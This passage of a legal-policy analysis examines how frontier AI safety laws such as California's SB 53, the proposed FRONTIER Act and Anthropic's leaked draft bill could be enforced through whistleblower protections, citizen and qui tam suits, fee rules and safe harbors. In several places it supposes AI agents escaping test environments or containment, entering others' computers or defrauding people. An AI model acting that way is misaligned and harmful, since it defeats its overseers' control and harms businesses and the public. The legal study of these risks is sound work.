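### What SB 53 and the federal bill protect

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting that it has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates.

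If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue for a court order to stop the retaliation and, after winning, recover legal fees. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This solves a problem Ganz and Koch describe, that employers can argue safety researchers who report a danger are merely doing their jobs. But it leaves out contractors, outside evaluators and most other staff, including an engineer on another team who notices a disabled monitor. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government, so that engineer could safely report a breach of the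 safety framework. The general law would not protect the engineer for reporting a danger that involved no violation. New York's general law does cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, which partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protection.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill more of the gaps in whistleblower protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025 with senators from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the House. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would also cover reports of weak security that could let someone steal a model. People could not waive these rights by contract. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

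Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. An OpenAI employee who gave the Midas Project internal messages about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have taken a large risk, even if the messages proved a violation. A legislature that wanted citizen suits to enforce an AI safety law would have to decide whether to protect insiders who talk to the plaintiffs' lawyers, because without that protection the people allowed to sue would have no safe way to get the evidence.

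Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. It protects people who go public if, for instance, the authorities fail to act on a report in time. The authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give a substantive response within three months. Ganz and Koch want similar deadlines in American AI laws, because people who expect nothing to happen tend not to report.

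### Protection, rewards and a right to sue

A law that stops a company from firing a whistleblower does not pay that person, and neither protection nor payment lets the person take the violation itself to court. Existing laws combine these in different ways:

| Law | Protection from retaliation | Reward | Right to sue over the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | For employees who handle serious risks | None | None |
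| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | For people who report serious dangers or violations | None | None |
| SEC program | For employees who report to the SEC | 10–30%, if sanctions exceed $1 million | None |
| False Claims Act | For employees, contractors and agents | 15–30% of the recovery | Yes, unless the government ends the case |

The right to sue is useful mainly when the government has good evidence and does nothing. Engstrom calls it a possible failsafe, because officials may prefer famous cases and easy ones and neglect those in between. But relators who sue for profit tend to test the limits of unclear rules, and courts may come to apply a law in ways the legislature never intended. He would therefore replace qui tam suits over government contracts with a simple reward for tips, and allow qui tam suits over tax fraud, where people who report it can currently earn only a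 reward.

By that reasoning, SB 53's framework duties are a poor fit for qui tam because their wording can be vague. Clearer duties, such as reporting an incident on time, would fit better. A reward for tips would instead leave the attorney general to decide which readings of the vague duties to take to court. But with only a reward, an insider who had proof of a serious violation could do nothing if the attorney general was uninterested.

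### Outside evaluators

Some developers let outside evaluators test models before release or examine their internal safeguards. An evaluator may see the same logs as an employee without depending on the developer for a salary, equity or a visa. Under SB 53, large developers' transparency reports must mention the evaluators' role, so a plaintiff may at least learn whom to ask.

Evaluators also have reasons to be cautious, since they usually sign confidentiality agreements and a developer can refuse to work again with one that helped somebody sue. Ganz and Koch would extend whistleblower protection to evaluators and their staff, and protect them when they assist an investigation. Even without that protection, a court could order an evaluator to produce its records once a suit survives the first motion to dismiss, though an employee's tip may still be necessary to get the suit that far.

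## What a suit costs, who would bring it, and how a statute could shape it

Even a plaintiff with good evidence has to decide whether a suit is worth its cost. In a simple model, a plaintiff sues when

p(sR + f) + m > c

The letters stand for the following:

- p is the chance of winning.
- R is the penalty the court would impose.
- s is the share of the penalty that the plaintiff keeps.
- f is the amount a losing defendant pays toward the plaintiff's legal costs.
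- m is the expected value to the plaintiff of everything else, such as a safer model or publicity.
- c is what the suit costs the plaintiff.

The plaintiff receives the share and the fees only after winning, but pays the costs either way. A legislature sets R, s and f directly. It also affects p and c, because a clear duty is cheaper to enforce than a vague one.

### One violation, three suits

Suppose a large developer releases a model without running a test it had promised in its safety framework. The penalty is $1 million, SB 53's maximum, and the law allows all three kinds of suit below. Assume that a trial costs the plaintiff $500,000, the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, and a winner normally recovers $400,000 in fees. These three figures are invented. The trial cost is about four times the inflation-adjusted average for an environmental citizen suit in the early 1980s, because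 the plaintiff would need technical experts and could not rely on public monitoring reports.

| | Citizen suit | Qui tam suit | Nonprofit's injunction suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's share of the penalty (sR) | $0 | $250,000 (25%) | No penalty |
| Fees if the plaintiff wins (f) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 on average |
| Expected income, p(sR + f) | $200,000 | $325,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost (c) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
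| Other value needed to justify suing (m) | $300,000 | $175,000 | $400,000 |

The fee figure for the injunction suit is lower because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) doesn't provide for attorney's fees. A winner must request them under a separate statute on suits that benefit the public, and the table's figure rests on the assumption that judges grant half of these requests.

None of the suits recovers what it costs to bring. A nonprofit might still sue because it wants the developer to run the test, and its donors may too. It would prefer the citizen suit, which can also produce a court order and has a better fee rule.

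The qui tam suit looks closest to breaking even in the table, which leaves out the risk to the insider's career. An engineer at Anthropic could lose about $280,000 a year in equity, going by the self-reported pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite. An even chance of losing one year's equity adds $140,000 to the expected cost, so the engineer would have to value the other benefits at $315,000 to break even, slightly more than the nonprofit in the citizen suit. If a lawyer pays the costs in return for part of the recovery, the case has to make money without m, because m benefits only the client.

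### When a share of the penalty is too small

Without m, the plaintiff breaks even when sR equals c/p − f, which is $600,000 in this example. A share of 15 to 30% of a $1 million penalty is only $150,000 to $300,000. Either the case has to be much stronger or the penalty much larger:

| Plaintiff's share | Chance of winning needed if the penalty is $1 million | Penalty needed if the chance is 50% |
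|---|---|---|
| 15% | 91% | $4.0 million |
| 25% | 77% | $2.4 million |
| 30% | 71% | $2.0 million |

A relator is in a far worse position if the government declines to help. Only about one in ten of the declined suits Engstrom studied ended with a recovery. At those odds, even a 30% share would cover the relator's costs only if the penalty exceeded $15 million. If the government joined and did most of the work, the relator's costs might fall to $100,000, of which $80,000 would be recoverable, and the chance of success might rise to 90%. With a 15% share, the relator would then receive about $207,000 on average. With a penalty as small as SB 53's, the reward would mostly go to relators who already have the government's support.

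Daily penalties have the opposite effect. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the House, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Only attorneys general could sue under it. But if a legislature copied that penalty and gave relators a 15% share, a 30-day violation could earn the relator $4.5 million. A lawyer could then break even with a 10% chance of winning.

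The model also leaves out settlement. A developer that expects to spend $2 million on its defense might pay several hundred thousand dollars to settle a weak case, so weak cases are more attractive to bring than these tables show.

### Too many suits or too few

William Landes and Richard Posner examined the first problem in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). Because investigations are expensive and collecting a fine is not, a government can deter violations cheaply by catching a few violators and fining them heavily. If private enforcers keep the fine, raising it gives more people a reason to look for violations, and society can spend more on enforcement than the extra deterrence is worth. Officials can also overlook a harmless breach of an overly broad rule, but a private enforcer who earns money from each breach is less likely to do so.

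If a legislature raised SB 53's penalty to attract insiders, it would therefore also attract people who search published frameworks for missing headings. It could avoid this by rewarding only information that was not already public. But A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out in 1980 that private enforcers can also do too little, because they ignore violations that cost more to pursue than the fine is worth, which is the problem with the $1 million penalty in the example.

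Steven Shavell's *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (1997) explains in general terms why plaintiffs may sue more or less often than is best for society. They may sue too often because they do not count the costs that a suit imposes on the defendant and the courts. But they also do not count the benefit to strangers when the threat of a suit makes other companies more careful, and these two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

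Either error could occur with AI. Suppose a $300,000 improvement to a test environment would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of an escape that would cost 10,000 businesses $10,000 each. The improvement prevents $1 million in expected losses, so the developer should make it. But no business would spend $500,000 to recover $10,000, so the developer has little to fear from them unless they can sue as a class. On the other hand, if a framework lacks a required heading and the law imposes daily penalties, somebody will probably sue, and the two sides may spend millions on a change that doesn't make any model safer.

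The number of suits therefore doesn't prove whether developers are behaving well or badly. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005), Matthew Stephenson argued that agencies are often better placed than legislatures or courts to decide which rules private plaintiffs should be able to enforce. An agency knows where its enforcement falls short and can revise its decisions as it learns more.

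New York's AI office would be a natural place to try this if the legislature gave it the power. The office could first allow suits over missing documents, then over violations of containment rules once it had written precise enough rules. But an agency that neglects its own duties could also shut out the plaintiffs who would make up for that neglect. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would reduce this risk a little.

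### Notice, takeover and veto

A notice period prevents unnecessary suits, but sixty days may be too long when AI agents are escaping containment. The FRONTIER Act requires state attorneys general to notify the US Attorney General before they sue, but lets them send the notice on the day they file if earlier notice is not feasible. A citizen suit clause could also allow same-day notice for containment failures.

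The FRONTIER Act also suggests a way to deal with sham enforcement, such as South Carolina's suit against Laidlaw. Under the bill, a federal suit would suspend a state's earlier suit over the same violations, but the state's suit would resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A government that sued only to block another plaintiff, then dropped the case, would only delay that plaintiff's suit. A cheap settlement might still count as a binding decision, so a statute for private suits should also require a judge to check that the settlement is adequate.

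Letting the government take over a case makes the case more likely to succeed and provides staff that a small nonprofit lacks. A power to end the case would keep enforcement under an accountable official and, for federal laws, weaken the Article II objection, but it would also let an administration protect a company it favors. A state law could instead give the attorney general 60 days to object to a suit in writing, with public reasons that a judge could review. Under that rule, The Midas Project would at least have learned why California did not want OpenAI's framework tested in court.

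### Who may sue, and for what

An injury requirement keeps out plaintiffs with no connection to the violation, and federal courts require one in any case. But in AI cases it also excludes many of the people who know most about the violation. A state could instead specify who may sue in its own courts. For violations of containment duties, it could allow suits by anyone whose computers a developer's agents have entered or tried to enter. For violations involving published documents, it could allow suits by organizations it has approved in advance, as EU countries do with consumer groups. Either rule would exclude law firms that file template complaints without a client.

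Limiting suits to documents makes them much cheaper. Suppose a developer has not published its framework, and a group can sue for $30,000 with a 95% chance of winning all of that back. Its expected fee award is $28,500, so the suit is worthwhile without any added reward if the document is worth at least $1,500 to the group. However, the group could not use such a suit to get a stronger safeguard.

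Allowing orders but not penalties would remove the bounty but weaken deterrence. One compromise is to have the first suit produce an order and to impose penalties only if the developer disobeys it, though a first violation would still carry no penalty.

### Rewards and fees

Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, regardless of who gets the money. A legislature could therefore give the relator in the example $600,000 of the $1 million penalty without weakening deterrence. Replacing a fixed percentage with a minimum reward would solve the problem of small fines.

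Fee rules matter more to nonprofits, which would usually get no share. Even if winners recovered all their costs, a plaintiff with an even chance of winning would expect to lose half of its costs. A judge could compensate for this risk by awarding more than the lawyers' normal fees. The US Supreme Court ruled this out for federal environmental suits in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), but the California Supreme Court allowed it under state law in *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001). Doubling the fee award in the example would reduce the citizen suit's shortfall from $300,000 to $100,000.

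A rule that made every loser pay the winner's fees would have the opposite effect. If the developer spent $2 million on its defense, an even chance of having to repay it would add $1 million to the plaintiff's expected costs. Hardly any nonprofit could take that risk. The environmental statutes' narrower rule discourages frivolous suits without deterring others.

### Dangerous information

Court records are normally public, so if a trial examined whether a model's safeguards stop people from making weapons, someone could learn from the records how to get around the safeguards. Judges already restrict access to trade secrets to the lawyers and experts in a case. An AI statute could also have plaintiffs file their complaints under seal, as in qui tam suits, and have a neutral expert read the most sensitive files for the judge.

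Under the FRONTIER Act, if an official thinks a developer has removed too much from the public version of an audit report, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can read the full report in private and decide. Outsiders cannot ask for this review, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. A statute could let an approved organization ask a judge to conduct the same review. Such a suit would cost little and make it harder for a developer to hide an embarrassing failure by calling it a security risk.

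### Safe harbors and certification

A safe harbor protects a developer that has taken specified precautions, and it can reward companies for looking for their own mistakes. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, for example, gave a company a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing or review and followed a recognized risk management framework.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, and includes safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

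Ball's best argument is that negligence cases would have judges and juries without technical training set the first real safety standards, and that the accidents that reached court would determine what those standards covered. A certifier with its own experts could review a model before anyone was hurt. Ball also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% in the federal program for vaccine injuries.

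The comparison with other basic technologies is less convincing. Ball notes that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company and argues that AI, which has even more uses, should get similar treatment. But unlike phone companies, AI developers test whether their newest products make users better at fraud, and they can and do train those products to refuse. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to bypass a model's rules, and he says only the developer could take primary responsibility for them.

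Ball writes that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should face tort liability", so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under his system. The protection from liability he proposes would matter when a criminal used a released model, where a plaintiff already has trouble linking the harm to the developer. A legislature that adopted this protection should at least end it when a developer misleads its certifier, and let somebody besides the certifier ask a court to enforce that condition.

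### Where legislatures have allowed private suits

In the fall of 2025, California enacted SB 53 and, about two weeks later, SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine when a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone who suffers an injury in fact from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

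California let people sue AI companies when a violation would have an identifiable victim. A lonely teenager who gets no help from a chatbot has been harmed in a way that someone reading a developer's safety framework has not. The $1,000 minimum in damages also makes small injuries worth pursuing, and it could add up to very large sums in a class action.

Colorado's 2024 law had the strictest kind of bar on private suits. As enacted, it gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it and provided no basis for a private right of action under that law "or any other law". Those last words stop plaintiffs from using a breach of the law's duties as grounds for a suit under another statute, as does the bar in California's consumer privacy act. The legislature later postponed the Colorado law's start date from February to June 2026.

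A statute giving outsiders a broad right to sue would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state AI bills up to June 2026, reports that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

### The case against private rights of action

Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, make the fullest case against private enforcement of AI laws. Writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, they call such suits "vigilante actions" and want to reserve private litigation for people who have been injured. They worry that lawyers will look for technical violations that harmed nobody and use the threat of huge penalties to force settlements.

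A federal law on unwanted calls and texts lets consumers recover up to $1,500 per call or text, with no overall limit. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. Under disability law, one woman filed more than 600 suits against hotels over their websites, although she did not plan to stay at them. She withdrew her cases after the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether she had standing.

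These examples, like the false patent suits, show that a fixed payment for each violation can produce many suits over trivial violations. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI. The call law applies to millions of messages from thousands of businesses, many of which can't afford a defense, whereas the large developers covered by SB 53 can. Goldberg and Hansen also focus mainly on AI that influences decisions about jobs, insurance and health care, not on catastrophic risk.

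They write that lawyers would keep the statutory penalties, but penalties in federal environmental citizen suits go to the Treasury. They also say the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a suit over an inaccurate online profile should be dismissed for lack of standing. The Court sent the case back for a fuller analysis, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit found that the plaintiff had standing.

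Their argument about judgment is harder to answer. When something goes wrong, an official can find out whether the developer or a customer was at fault, then decide whether a fine would help or the company should just fix the model. A lawyer working for a share of the penalty has little reason to accept a fix alone. A notice period in which the developer could correct the violation would provide some of that flexibility, and removing the bounty would provide more. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a qui tam law for AI than against a citizen suit for a court order.

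They also say that existing law compensates the injured, but compensation comes after an injury, and SB 53's duties are meant to prevent one.

### Model bills for the injured

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The bills would expand private suits, but only for people who have already suffered harm. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm from their models even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

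The bill would let "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, alone or as part of a class, but not a researcher who had only read about a skipped test. The attorney general could seek court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation. Because the bill makes developers liable for harm but does not prescribe precautions, it is unclear what a court could order before a disaster. If an accident killed 99 people without reaching any of the bill's other thresholds for catastrophic harm, their families would have to rely on other law, which the bill preserves.

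Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is an advantage because the developer has most of the evidence. The developer would also have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of, at least until the expected damages exceeded what it could pay.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms. It would establish that frontier models are products, so injured people could sue under a state's existing product liability law. Following an official rule or an industry standard would not be a complete defense, which is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposal.

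The most useful clause for other kinds of suit would require developers to keep test results, logs of model behavior and incident reports for at least six years after a release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could infer that they would have been unfavorable to it. In a citizen suit over a skipped test, this rule would improve the plaintiff's chances without any bounty, because a developer with no record of the test would have trouble persuading a judge that it had run it.

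Like the Future of Life Institute, Goldberg and Hansen would leave it to public officials to act before anyone is hurt. They disagree with the institute about how easily a victim should win a lawsuit afterward.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal think tank, called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees on July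 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials much better tools than SB 53 does. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could get injunctions as well as daily penalties. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer protect itself by promising very little. If the department found an imminent catastrophic risk, it could suspend a model on its own authority, initially for up to 45 days.

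The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers with access to staff and unredacted records. A verifier could refer violations to the attorneys general, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It would do some of the work that insiders do now, without needing standing or risking a career. But the developer would be its client, and the bill would make the verifier immune from nearly all suits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

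The bill would give outsiders very few rights. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's. A developer could challenge an order suspending its model through a hearing and an expedited court case. The bill has no equivalent procedure for someone who thinks the department should have issued an order but did not.

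The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's act as laws it would preempt. General laws such as the UCL would survive, but a private plaintiff could no longer base a UCL claim on SB 53. The plaintiff might base the claim on the new federal duty instead, as the customers in *Rose v. Bank of America* did with another federal law. Developers would argue that Congress chose the enforcers and meant to exclude everyone else. Congress could settle the question for developers with a sentence like Colorado's, or for plaintiffs with one preserving such claims.

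Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) says the block could last up to 45 days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

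Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that under the draft, the judge would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would probably defeat the freeze that the four nonprofits want in San Francisco and could stop a state attorney general from getting a similar order.

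*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft bill with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on security and containment failures than the FRONTIER Act.

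Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge could block a dangerous model only if the Commerce Department asked. The best argument for involving a judge is that an administration could otherwise use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. But an administration can also protect a company it likes, as the Justice Department tried to do for xAI. Under the draft, it could do so by not asking the judge to act. If Congress does not trust the department to decide these cases alone, that is also a reason to let others bring them.
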